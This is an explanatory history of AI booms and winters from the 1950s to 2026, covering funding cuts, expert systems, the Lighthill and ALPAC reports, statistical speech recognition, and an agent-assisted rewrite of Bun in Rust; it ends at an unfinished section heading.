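# Why AI Progress Seemed to Accelerate After the AI Winters, from the 1990s to the 2020s

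## How AI's prospects looked in the 1990s and how they look now

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds programs for tasks people do by thinking, such as playing chess, understanding speech or writing other programs. In the 1990s it had a poor reputation. Many companies had given up AI products they had bought in the 1980s, governments had moved research money elsewhere, and mathematical proofs supported the existence of some of the obstacles. Thirty years later, the situation looks reversed. Programs beat the strongest human players at chess and Go, driverless taxis carry passengers, and software engineers give large pieces of work to language models, which are programs that learn to produce text and code from very large amounts of both. People who remember the earlier period often describe the change as a sudden acceleration. Whether progress did suddenly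 accelerate, and why, depends on what one measures.

Accounts of AI's history usually mix up capability, money and expectation. Capability means what a system can do on a stated task under stated conditions. Money means grants, investment and sales, and expectation means what people believe AI will soon do and how much they talk about it. These can move in opposite directions. In 1971 Terry Winograd, then a doctoral student at MIT, wrote SHRDLU, a program that answered typed English questions about a simulated table of coloured blocks. The historian Thomas Haigh recounts in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the published dialogue led researchers to expect the same techniques to lead to programs that understood language in general. Winograd later said that he had scripted the dialogue carefully and that the program never worked reliably, even in its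 world of blocks. Expectation had risen much further than capability. Acceleration here means a rise in the rate at which capability improves, and more investment or headlines are not enough to establish it.

In the summer of 1956, mathematicians and computer scientists met for about eight weeks at Dartmouth College, at a workshop for which John McCarthy had coined the name "artificial intelligence". Large promises and government grants followed. In the mid-1970s the British and American governments cut their support. Many histories, including IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*, call this the first AI winter, a period in which funding for and interest in AI fall sharply after high expectations. Haigh disagrees, and argues that the research community grew steadily through the 1970s. Funding returned in the early 1980s and fell again at the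 end of the decade. In 1997 IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In 2012 AlexNet, a program from the University of Toronto, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and investors returned. AlphaGo, from Google's laboratory DeepMind, beat professional Go players in the mid-2010s. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. By 2026 programmers were setting "agents" to work for days at a time. These are language models that issue commands to a computer, read the results and continue.

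### Search, rules, networks and benchmarks

Much of early AI was search. A program starts from a situation, lists the possible moves, lists the moves possible after each of those, and continues until some sequence reaches the goal. The number of sequences grows quickly. A chess player has on average 35 legal moves per turn and a Go player 200, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Google’s New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go*. Looking four turns ahead means considering about 1.5 million sequences in chess and 1.6 billion in Go. Programmers add heuristics, which are rules of thumb for choosing which branches to skip. In chess, counting the pieces gives a fair idea of who is ahead, so a program can drop a line of play that loses a queen for nothing. Go has no similarly simple measure. Researchers at MIT in those years also simplified the simulated world, as in Winograd's blocks,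 until the number of possible actions was manageable.

An expert system relies on knowledge rather than long searches, reasoning from if-then rules that people write after questioning human specialists. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the best-known promoter of the approach, developed Mycin with his students to diagnose blood infections. "Knowledge engineers" interviewed doctors, drafted rules and ran them against test cases. When the program erred, they traced the error to the faulty rule and asked the doctors what to change. Feigenbaum held that a few hundred well-chosen rules would match a good professional. The showpiece in industry was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed for the computer maker DEC. It turned a customer's order into a manufacturing configuration, at first with 480 rules, and DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a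 year. The weakness of expert systems is that people have to supply every rule, so the systems have none for cases that nobody foresaw.

A neural network has no written rules of this kind. It consists of simple units, each of which takes some numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, multiplies each by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

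where b is one more adjustable number. What the network does depends on its weights, and training sets those. Haigh, in Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*, describes the most famous early example, the Mark I Perceptron that Frank Rosenblatt designed in the late 1950s: a 400-pixel camera, a single layer of 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs.

To train a network to read handwritten digits, the trainer gives it the brightness of each pixel in a picture of, say, a 7. The network outputs ten numbers, one for each digit. The trainer measures how far these are from the right answer (the error, E), changes the weights slightly to reduce E, and repeats this with many thousands of pictures. With one layer of weights it is fairly clear which to change, but with several layers, as in what researchers now call deep learning, a weight can affect the output by many routes. Back-propagation,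 which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams set out in *Nature* in 1986, deals with this problem. The program works backwards from the output, using the chain rule of calculus to find the rate ∂E/∂w at which the error changes with each weight w. It then replaces w with w − η ∂E/∂w, where η is a small step size. Nobody has to specify what distinguishes a 7 from other digits, but the method needs a great deal of data and arithmetic, and the finished weights do not correspond to pieces of knowledge that a person could read.

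Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In the ImageNet contest, which AlexNet won in 2012, programs had to sort more than a million images into 1,000 categories. AlexNet's error rate was 15 percent and the runner-up's was 26 percent, according to IEEE Spectrum. By 2017 many entrants had reached 5 percent, and the organisers ended the contest. The benchmark had become saturated, meaning that scores were so close to the maximum that it no longer separated one system from another. A benchmark is the closest thing the field has to a direct measure of capability, but only for the tasks it includes. A low error rate on ImageNet, for example, does not show how well the same network would read an X-ray.

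### The mood of the 1990s

Most of the surviving figures from the 1990s measure attention to AI. Haigh reports that in Google's large collection of digitised books, references to artificial intelligence grew steadily through the 1970s, shot up in the 1980s and then fell for two decades. By 2010 they were less than a third as frequent as at the peak and still declining. Combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, then dropped sharply and reached its low around 1999. Feigenbaum and Raj Reddy won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work in AI in 1994, but no one won it for AI work from 1995 through 2010.

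These figures agree, but they need careful interpretation. Counting the phrase "artificial intelligence" in books misses people who continued the work but stopped using the phrase. Prizes come late, so the missing awards are weak evidence that the period produced little. When the gap in awards ended in 2011, Judea Pearl won largely for research he had brought together in a 1988 book. Teaching hardly suffered. The main American computing societies' 1991 model curriculum made AI and robotics one of ten subject areas for every student, and Haigh found no sign that university courses later disappeared. He also warns that the slump may have been Anglo-American, since AI funding and publications in South Korea rose through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

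Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, used a more careful design to study newspaper coverage. They collected the more than 3 million articles that the *New York Times* published between January 1986 and May 2016 and extracted every paragraph containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", a little over 8,000 in all. Three paid workers rated how relevant each paragraph was to AI, how optimistic or pessimistic it was about AI's future, and whether it expressed any of a list of hopes and fears. The workers agreed 97 percent of the time on relevance and 70 percent on whether a paragraph was optimistic or pessimistic. Fast and Horvitz then kept the relevant paragraphs, grouped them into articles, and divided each year's count by the total number of articles the newspaper published that year.

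AI coverage in the *Times* fell from the start of the winter, which the study dates to 1987, and reached its lowest point in 1995. It climbed steeply from late 2009. The fear that AI was making too little progress peaked early, in 1988, when the industry was shrinking. But over the full thirty years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one. If that ratio also held when coverage was low, the few articles the *Times* ran on AI in 1995 were mostly hopeful.

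Coverage was already rising about three years before AlexNet, so AlexNet cannot have started the recovery. Fast and Horvitz say the cause is unclear, but they mention the renewed use of neural networks for speech and images, and a front-page story about a meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar in California. Their data come from one newspaper and begin in 1986, near the peak of the boom, so they do not show the earlier rise. For the individual hopes and fears, one worker's vote was enough to attach a label. Fast and Horvitz checked these labels by hand for only one fear, military uses of AI, and about a fifth were wrong. The yearly article counts do not depend on that rule and are more reliable.

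People inside the field sounded gloomier than the newspapers. Rodney Brooks, a robot builder who would take over MIT's AI laboratory in 1997, wrote in 1991 that "Nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more." He thought the field had retreated into specialised subproblems. Brooks was arguing for his own approach, which used simple robots that react directly to their surroundings, so he had some reason to portray the rest of the field as stagnant. But David Brée, who led the AI group at the University of Manchester, was about as pessimistic in 1994, when he told Haigh, then a student there, that AI was mostly "thrashing around" with perhaps three islands of success. The newest of the three was neural networks. According to IEEE Spectrum, both rule-based AI and neural networks were out of academic fashion by the 1990s, but Haigh remembers networks as new and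 exciting in the middle of that decade, so opinion probably varied by department.

The best-known forecast of the decade came from Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, who told the *New York Times* after Deep Blue's victory in 1997 that "it may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go". Less than twenty years later, AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to nil. Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, said at the time that he had expected to wait another five to ten years. Marvin Minsky of MIT was too optimistic when he wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. A generation later, the field was in the slump of the 1990s. Informed people have been poor at predicting when advances in AI will come, and their forecasts are better evidence of the mood at the time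 than of how far the technology had to go.

### Arguments that machines could never do it

Some critics thought AI's failures were due to more than bad luck. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972 and reissued it in 1992 as *What Computers Still Can't Do*. He argued that beginners at driving or chess follow rules, but an experienced driver sees the situation and responds, and would struggle to state any rule. Dreyfus denied that experts were still following the rules unconsciously. He also argued that applying a rule requires knowing which features of the situation matter. If a further rule determines that, applying it raises the same problem, and so on without end. He held that people escape this regress because their bodies, needs and lifetime of dealing with things, which a program with a list of facts lacks, make what matters stand out before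 they start to reason.

Dreyfus's argument has held up well as a diagnosis of the AI of his day. The largest attempt to write common sense down, Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, began in the early 1980s and has grown to some 30 million rules by Haigh's count, without delivering the general understanding that Lenat hoped for. The main reply is that the argument works against programs that run on explicit rules, and a trained network does not need any. Its designers never list what is relevant in a picture of a 7. Dreyfus anticipated this reply. In 1992 he discussed networks at some length and objected that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared enough of human life and needs to find the same things alike. This claim is empirical and much narrower than his original one. Alan Turing had made a more basic reply in 1950, that people may follow no rules they could state and still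 behave according to laws that a machine could imitate.

The other famous argument comes from mathematical logic. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules from which a machine could in principle derive every consequence. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that for any such system F that is consistent (it never proves a contradiction) and includes ordinary arithmetic, one can construct a sentence G that in effect states "F does not prove G". F cannot prove G, so G is true. The Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that this theorem shows that minds are not machines. He reasoned that some formal system F captures whatever a given machine can prove. A human mathematician who understands Gödel's proof can see that the sentence G for that F is true, but the machine cannot prove it. The mathematician is therefore not that machine, and since the same reasoning applies to every machine, he is not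 a machine at all. The Oxford mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose took up the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He added that if human insight goes beyond all computation, the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate, and he looked for that process in a future theory of quantum gravity.

Hilary Putnam had pointed out in 1960 that the problem is the claim that the mathematician "can see that G is true". The mathematician can prove only that if F is consistent then G is true, and F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, one has to know that F is consistent. That is reasonable for a small textbook system, but nobody knows how to check the consistency of a system complicated enough to capture everything a human mathematician can prove, and mathematicians do sometimes contradict themselves. In 1994 Penrose tried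 to avoid this step by supposing that we know our own reasoning to be sound. David Chalmers replied the following year that this supposition by itself leads to a contradiction, whether or not we are machines. Lucas and Penrose never accepted the replies, but most logicians do. Even if the argument were right, it would apply only to a certain kind of mathematical insight and would not limit a machine's ability to play Go, drive or translate, since none of these requires proving G.

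### What worked under other names

As the phrase "artificial intelligence" was going out of use, researchers were making progress on several of the field's old problems. Haigh's clearest example, in Communications of the ACM, is speech recognition. Sounds alone do not determine the words, so a listener also has to use grammar and meaning. Grammar is complicated too, since "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana" look alike but have different structures. In the 1970s most AI researchers concluded that a program must know a great deal about the world, for instance that fruit flies exist and time flies do not, before it could deal with such sentences.

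A group at IBM under Fred Jelinek used statistics to recognise speech. Given a stretch of sound A, their program searched for the words W that maximised P(A | W) × P(W). The first factor is the probability that someone saying those words would produce those sounds. The second is the probability of that string of words occurring in English, which the program estimated by counting which words follow which in a large body of text. "Recognise speech" and "wreck a nice beach" sound much alike, but the first is more probable according to the counts. The method used no rules written by linguists, and Jelinek joked that the system improved whenever he fired one. Large bodies of text were hard to find before the web. IBM's best source was 100 million words of legal documents that it had digitised while fighting an antitrust case.

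In 1984 the IBM system could reliably transcribe speech from a vocabulary of five thousand words, but a mainframe took all night to process each sentence. By the end of the 1990s Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a product from veterans of the IBM and Carnegie Mellon teams, gave usable transcription of continuous speech on a home computer. The basic approach had stayed the same while processors and storage became far cheaper. Statistical methods also spread to parsing, the analysis of a sentence into its grammatical parts, and by about 1992 they were displacing hand-written rules in mainstream research. These large gains in capability came while conference attendance was falling towards its low. Nobody at IBM had classed Jelinek's work on speech as AI.

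Methods for reasoning under uncertainty also changed. Some expert systems gave a degree of confidence for their conclusions, but calculated it by more or less arbitrary rules. Judea Pearl replaced these rules with Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each node is an uncertain fact and each arrow a direct influence. Suppose a burglary and an earthquake each have an independent 1 percent chance of happening tonight, and that either will certainly set off the alarm while nothing else can. If the alarm rings, the chance of a burglary is 0.01 / 0.0199, or about 50 percent. If the radio then reports an earthquake, that chance falls back to 1 percent, because the earthquake fully explains the alarm. The rule "if alarm, then probably burglary" doesn't allow for this revision, but a Bayesian network makes it automatically because every probability is calculated from the same table. Stuart Russell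 and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), which quickly became the standard textbook, gave such methods a central place.

Neural networks had a commercial success in the same decade. Researchers at Bell Labs, including Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, trained networks to read handwritten digits, at first with data from the US Postal Service, which wanted to automate ZIP code reading. In 1996 NCR built the technology into its machines for reading bank cheques. Digits suited the method well because there were only ten categories and plenty of examples. Haigh notes that networks stayed marginal until the 2010s despite this success. The people who worked on them mostly called their work "machine learning" or "pattern recognition", partly because the name "AI" had become a liability. Expert systems also survived in some form, as companies continued to automate decisions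 with coded rules and called it business logic.

Anyone who judged AI in 1999 only by the work labeled "AI" would have missed most of this progress, and would have been more surprised by later advances than the technical record warranted. This does not mean that progress was steady throughout. Haigh's history is a narrative with no common measure of progress, so it cannot show whether speech recognition improved faster in the 1990s than image recognition did after 2012.

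### A software port in 2026

A well-documented programming job illustrates what AI can do now. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, outside a browser, and developers download it more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves after use. Mistakes in doing this kept causing crashes and leaks. Rust, another language, catches many of these mistakes before the program runs, but switching meant rewriting all 535,496 lines, excluding comments, without changing the program's behaviour. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimated that this would take a small team of engineers a full year. Using agents running on a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, a language model from Anthropic, he did it in 11 days.

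Sumner began with about three hours of discussion with the model, which produced a guide to turning Zig patterns into Rust ones. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. He tried the procedure on three files before running it on all 1,448. The first full run failed within about two minutes because agents sharing one copy of the code were wiping out each other's changes. Sumner banned the commands responsible and divided the work among four copies with 16 agents each. For every file one agent translated, two more looked for errors without seeing the translator's reasoning, and a fourth made the corrections. At its peak the system wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, though none of the code ran at first. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation took about two days, and that the agents then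 spent some 12 hours clearing roughly 1,600 errors that stopped the code from compiling. The next step was getting Bun's existing tests to pass. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading output, and when he found a fault, he changed the agents' instructions rather than the code.

Sumner is not neutral, since he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. His figure of a year for a human team is an estimate, because no human team did the same job for comparison. The task also suited the method unusually well. The old program specified exactly what the new one had to do, and the tests, about a million separate checks, did not depend on which language Bun was written in. Most software projects start with neither, so the 11 days this job took are a poor guide to how long agents would need to design something new.

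Others have since checked parts of the result. Willison (2026), a software developer, searched the installed files of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on 19 July and found the names of 563 Rust source files from the new Bun. He concluded that the new Bun was already running on millions of devices. The software company Prisma ran one test script on both versions of Bun. With the old version, memory use passed 900 megabytes after about 96 rounds and kept climbing until the system shut the process down. With the new version, it levelled off at about 118 megabytes over 4,096 rounds.

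## How AI funding collapsed in the 1970s and 1980s

AI was booming when the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held its annual meeting in 1984. Large companies were opening AI groups, startups were multiplying and governments were spending heavily. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel discussion at the meeting, which Yale researcher Drew McDermott introduced by describing how the boom might end. He imagined that within five years the Pentagon's Strategic Computing programme had collapsed because its driverless vehicles did not work, Japan's Fifth Generation computer project had failed, and the Japanese government had left computing. In this scenario, every startup had also failed, big companies had lost interest, nobody could get funding for AI, and researchers had hurriedly renamed their projects. McDermott said some people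 called this the "AI Winter", a name derived from nuclear winter, the global cooling that scientists feared would follow an atomic war. He did not think the scenario was very likely, even in a milder form.

Much of McDermott's scenario came true. The Pentagon's research agency gave up on its driverless vehicle, the Japanese project missed its main goals, most makers of specialised AI computers failed, Texas Instruments left the field, and researchers renamed their work. The scenario was too bleak in places, since Japan kept its project going into the 1990s and some research, notably on speech recognition, continued to go well.

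The other panelists disagreed about whether disappointment would lead to cuts. Roger Schank, also of Yale, thought it would, and he saw the danger in big business. He said companies were staffing AI groups with people who had read a book or two. The groups would produce less than expected, and company presidents would complain to senior people at the Defense Department. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, the designer of XCON, replied that customers with false hopes would simply become better informed. Ron Ohlander, who worked for the Pentagon's research agency, expected some companies to fail but government funding to hold steady or grow. AI researchers had already been through two rounds of cuts by then. In both, a small number of sponsors had funded research on the strength of ambitious promises and then asked for a review.

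### Machine translation and the 1966 review

In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM gave a public demonstration of a program that translated Russian into English. It had a vocabulary of 250 words and translated 49 sentences that the demonstrators had selected. Newspapers were enthusiastic. Over the next decade the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation paid for research on machine translation, largely because they wanted to read Soviet science. At their request, the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) in 1964 to review the research, under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories.

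ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) first examined whether the government needed machine translation, and found more translators than jobs. The federal employment service in Washington had about 500 translators looking for work and no requests for a full-time translator. The committee then examined four systems' translations of the same Russian article on space biology. One system translated guinea pigs as "maritime piglets", and another gave strings of alternatives for the reader to choose from. In a test with physics documents, people who read raw machine output were 10 percent less accurate and 21 percent slower than people who read a human translation, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. Human correction helped, but when the Georgetown project tried it in 1962, the corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human ones. The committee concluded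 that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect".

John Hutchins, a historian of machine translation, accepts that the translations were poor but finds faults in ALPAC's review. ALPAC pointed out that the sentences from 1954 were more readable than the output of ten years later. Hutchins (1996) objects in *ALPAC* that the 1954 program handled only sentences its builders had prepared for, whereas the later systems had to translate a previously unseen article. ALPAC also put government spending at $20 million. Hutchins thinks $12–13 million is closer, because ALPAC's total included foreign projects, loosely related linguistics and a good deal of computer equipment.

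Hutchins shows that ALPAC was only partly responsible for the decline of machine translation research, though it usually gets the blame. The projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, and Georgetown received no funding after 1963. Projects at Wayne State University and the University of Texas continued after the review, until 1972 and 1975 respectively. When Nelson (1967) reported on the review in *Science*, only a small number of American institutions still had projects, and much of that decline must have come before the committee published. ALPAC's larger effect was probably to keep funding from returning, and in the United States it did not return on any scale for about twenty years.

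There was also a change of name in 1966. Some of those involved feared that the report, read on its own, would end support for all research on computers and language. Pierce therefore wrote a separate statement recommending $2.5–3 million a year for "computational linguistics", as distinct from automatic translation. According to Hutchins, people kept quiet about any interest in machine translation for years afterwards.

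### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, was receiving a growing number of applications for AI research, and its chairman asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids, for an outsider's opinion. The *Lighthill Report* (1973), which took him two months, divided AI into advanced automation, computer studies of the brain and nervous system, and "building robots", in which he included programs that played games or stacked simulated blocks. Lighthill thought the first two had achieved respectable results, though fewer than their supporters had promised, and that each had more in common with neighbouring subjects than with the other. Robot building was supposed to connect them, but he found its results so discouraging that he doubted whether AI was a single field.

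He gave one general cause for the disappointments, the combinatorial explosion. The number of ways to combine items of knowledge grows far faster than the number of items. If a program has to consider every possible selection from n facts, there are 2ⁿ selections:

- 10 facts give 1,024
- 20 facts give about a million
- 100 facts give about 10³⁰

If each added fact doubles the number of combinations to try, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only 30 facts in the time the old one needed for 20. Lighthill noted that this combinatorial explosion had quickly cancelled the benefit of faster machines for theorem-proving programs. In his view, general methods had failed. Heuristics could reduce the number of combinations, but he regarded them as human knowledge that someone had to put in, one subject at a time. His example of success was Dendral, a program that inferred the structure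 of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. It worked because its designers had stored a great deal of detailed chemistry in it.

John McCarthy, who had named the field, replied to Lighthill's report in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He pointed out that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and that heuristics were their standard way to reduce it. He thought Lighthill's three divisions left out the main scientific question, which was how to represent information and solve problems, whether in an animal or a machine. McCarthy was not surprised that programs needed detailed knowledge, since much of the research was about how to represent it. He conceded that some people had been over-optimistic about general theorem provers. He also complained that many AI papers announced that a computer had done something new but barely explained how.

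Lighthill was right that the combinatorial explosion limits programs that try every possibility, and McCarthy did not dispute this. Lighthill's forecasts were less accurate. He considered recognition of handwritten characters "completely out of reach", but by 1996 neural networks were reading handwritten amounts on bank cheques. He also thought that, because of the explosion, systems that learned to recognise speech could handle only tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits, but IBM's statistical system reached five thousand words in 1984. He underestimated how much of the necessary knowledge a program could extract from examples.

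An overview published with Lighthill's report blames it for a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders, which lasted almost a decade. Research continued at a few universities, including Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex. It is less clear whether the report changed the council's mind. The overview describes Lighthill's task as giving an unbiased view, but Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important in the country.

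### Military money in the United States

American AI depended even more on a single source. As Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM, the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) reportedly provided more than half of the world's AI funding in the 1960s, most of it to MIT and Stanford. ARPA funded well-connected groups without formal competition and did not ask for specific results. Researchers made large promises. In 1960 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that in much less than 25 years machines would be able to do any job people do in organisations.

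Congress then tied ARPA's money to military needs. Many histories cite the Mansfield Amendment of 1969, but Haigh writes that the law explicitly prohibiting ARPA from funding work without a direct military purpose came in 1973. The agency also added "Defense" to its name, becoming DARPA. According to Haigh, Congress worried during the Vietnam War that the military had too much power over university research. Congress would probably have passed the restriction for that reason even if AI had been doing well.

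Disappointment did play a part in at least one case. In 1971 DARPA began a five-year programme on speech understanding, hoping for a system that would obey a pilot's spoken commands. Carnegie Mellon's Harpy came closest to the goals, but the sentences a speaker might say had to be specified in advance. DARPA officials felt cheated and ended a contract worth $3 million a year. Accounts usually date this to 1974, but the research teams demonstrated their systems in 1976, so the details are uncertain. The roboticist Hans Moravec later told Daniel Crevier, who wrote a history of AI, that researchers had promised DARPA too much and delivered less, then promised even more in their next proposal because they felt unable to promise less. Moravec recalled people at the agency saying that some of these researchers needed to be taught a lesson by having their $2 million-a-year contracts cut to almost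 nothing.

### Whether the 1970s were a winter

Haigh tested the idea of a 1970s AI winter using membership figures for SIGART, the AI interest group of the ACM, the main American computing society. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. Its membership grew roughly 19 percent a year before the supposed winter and 23 percent a year during it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50 percent from 1969 to 1978, and by the end of that period one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART. Attendance at the main international AI conference reached nearly 1,000 in 1977.

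Membership is good evidence of interest, and it covers far more people than the memoirs do. It is a poor measure of funding, because a student who joined to get the newsletter counted as much as a professor who ran a laboratory. A few years later, SIGART's bulletin described American AI as a few highly visible sites, many small ones, and scattered researchers in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to them. Membership could easily have grown among the small sites and scattered researchers while the big laboratories lost contracts.

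Moravec's account has the opposite limitation. It shows that some large contracts shrank and how people at the centre explained it, but it is a recollection that another writer published many years later. As Haigh points out in Communications of the ACM, people at the elite laboratories were also the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs, so their bad years came to be seen as bad years for the whole field. Settling the question would require figures for total AI spending in each year, which neither kind of evidence provides.

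The United States did not have an AI winter in the 1970s if a winter requires both funding and interest to fall. Several important laboratories there had a funding crisis, but the field as a whole grew. The term fits Britain better, because the loss of confidence there was lasting and extended to the main funder. The 1969 book *Perceptrons*, which histories often list among the causes of this period's funding problems, dealt with the limits of one approach, simple neural networks, and not with AI funding as a whole.

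### Expert systems and what they cost to keep

The 1980s boom also brought in private money. Expert systems had become easier to start building because Edward Feigenbaum's group had removed the medical rules from Mycin. This left Emycin, a "shell", or general program for drawing conclusions from rules. A company could buy a shell and have its own specialists' knowledge written into it as rules. Startups sold shells, and other companies charged to write the rules.

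Changing the rules later was difficult. Suppose a system for configuring computers has a rule that adds a controller whenever an order includes too many disk drives. The new controller takes up a slot and draws power, so it may trigger rules about cabinets and power supplies. When the manufacturer introduces a new disk drive, someone has to find every rule it affects. DEC's configuration system XCON started with 480 rules, which make 114,960 pairs. Doubling the rules roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Most pairs never interact, but maintainers have to know which ones do.

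By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems, according to Communications of the ACM. Whether this was worthwhile depends on how much the systems saved. DEC claimed more than $40 million a year, while other accounts give $40 million over six years, or about $6.7 million a year. If each employee cost $100,000 a year, an assumption for illustration, the staff would have cost $5.9 million a year, a small share of the higher estimate but most of the lower one.

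Few other companies could afford such a team. AI specialists were scarce and the boom had raised their wages, so firms that bought software to replace experts had to hire expensive specialists to maintain it. Haigh compares this software with relational databases, which also came out of research laboratories, won their inventors Turing Awards and reached the market through startups. Companies found databases useful enough to build their operations on, and Oracle, which sold them, became one of the most successful businesses in the world.

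Signs of weak demand appeared well before the collapse. At the 1984 panel, an audience member said he could not see any expert systems that worked in practice, apart from XCON, and asked for examples. John McDermott named several but, as McDermott and colleagues record, he had no direct knowledge of how much their owners used them or what the systems saved. He could vouch only for a few more at DEC. This was a poor answer for an industry already attracting large corporations, although he expected a much longer list within a few years.

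### The end of the Lisp machines

Many AI programs were written in Lisp, a language McCarthy had designed for handling symbols and lists rather than numbers. Ordinary computers ran it slowly, so two companies that grew out of MIT, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., sold expensive workstations with processors built for it. Their market collapsed in 1987, and an industry worth about half a billion dollars disappeared in roughly a year. General-purpose workstations from Sun Microsystems and others had become fast enough to run Lisp well. Software companies such as Lucid supplied versions of the language for them, so customers no longer had a reason to pay for special hardware. By the early 1990s most companies that depended on Lisp, including Lucid, had failed.

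The companies' failure was a disaster for investors, but it reflected a change in the hardware market rather than a decline in what AI could do. A researcher with a Sun workstation could run the same kind of program for less money.

### Strategic Computing and the Fifth Generation

Japan's trade ministry announced the Fifth Generation project in 1981 and set aside $850 million for it. The aim was to build computers that could hold conversations, translate languages, interpret pictures and reason like people. Feigenbaum campaigned in the United States for a response on the scale of the space shuttle programme, warning that Japan would overtake America in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. Britain started the £350 million Alvey programme, and Europe started ESPRIT. DARPA returned to AI on a large scale in 1983 with Strategic Computing.

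DARPA told Congress that the programme would produce military applications and chose a self-driving land vehicle as a test case. According to Haigh, the plan assumed that existing methods for vision, language and expert systems would be ready for large-scale use once computers became faster. By 1985 the agency had spent $100 million on 92 projects at 60 institutions. Schank told the 1984 panel that someone at the agency had complained to him of having more research money than researchers to fund.

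In 1987 Jack Schwarz took over the DARPA office that ran the programme. He dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and cut AI funding deeply. The agency abandoned the vehicle at the end of that year. Budget cuts under President Reagan had also made money tighter. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), as quoted by Haigh, describes DARPA's leaders sweeping the programme "under the carpet" and turning to high-performance computing for numerical work. None of the accounts describes angry company presidents complaining to the Pentagon, as Schank had feared. A missed goal, a sceptical new director and a smaller budget are enough to explain the cuts.

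Strategic Computing did produce some useful results. Research it funded at Carnegie Mellon became an important foundation for later self-driving vehicles. The military used DART, a planning program that survived the cuts, in the 1991 Gulf War. DART's defenders claim that it repaid everything DARPA had ever invested in AI.

The Fifth Generation project ended in June 1992 without meeting its 1981 goals. Its failure hurt AI's reputation well beyond Japan, partly because Western researchers had used the project so effectively to raise money.

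### When the second winter ended

Almost everyone dates the start of this winter to the late 1980s, but accounts disagree about its end. The 2014 version of the encyclopedia entry *AI winter* gives 1987 to 1993. The 1993 end date fits the large government programmes, since the Fifth Generation project closed in 1992 and Roland and Shiman's history of Strategic Computing covers 1983 to 1993. Other accounts extend the winter to 2000, close to the low point in attendance at AI conferences. In Communications of the ACM, Haigh describes a two-decade slump lasting until about 2010, based on how often books mentioned AI and on the long gap in Turing Awards for the field. The early end dates therefore mark the end of the cuts and the late ones mark the return of public attention and prestige, but none is based on what AI programs could do.

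### Causes that the evidence supports

Reviews such as ALPAC's and Lighthill's get much of the blame for these collapses, but they look more like occasions for cuts than independent causes. The evidence for the following is stronger:

- A few sponsors paid for most of the work. One research council in Britain, or one agency in Washington, could put a laboratory in trouble by changing its policy, and for decades AI had few commercial products to fall back on.
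- Researchers promised general abilities on the strength of demonstrations with selected sentences or simulated blocks, and the promises came with dates.
- The methods did not extend well to larger problems. Search ran into the combinatorial explosion, and systems built from rules needed more human work as they grew.
- Expert systems needed skilled staff to maintain them, at a time when such people were scarce and expensive.
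- Cheaper general-purpose computers destroyed the market for Lisp machines. This explains why those companies failed, but not why governments cut research.
- Some of the pressure had little to do with AI, including the politics of the Vietnam War and the budget cuts of the Reagan years.

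## Proofs that learning machines had limits

Disappointed sponsors explain much of the pessimism about AI, but the pessimists also had mathematical reasons. From 1969 onwards, researchers published theorems showing that machines that learn from examples could not do certain things, or could not do them in a reasonable time. Most of these theorems are still true, but each applies only where its assumptions hold, and engineers often made progress by building systems that did not meet one of those assumptions.

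### One threshold unit and exclusive-or

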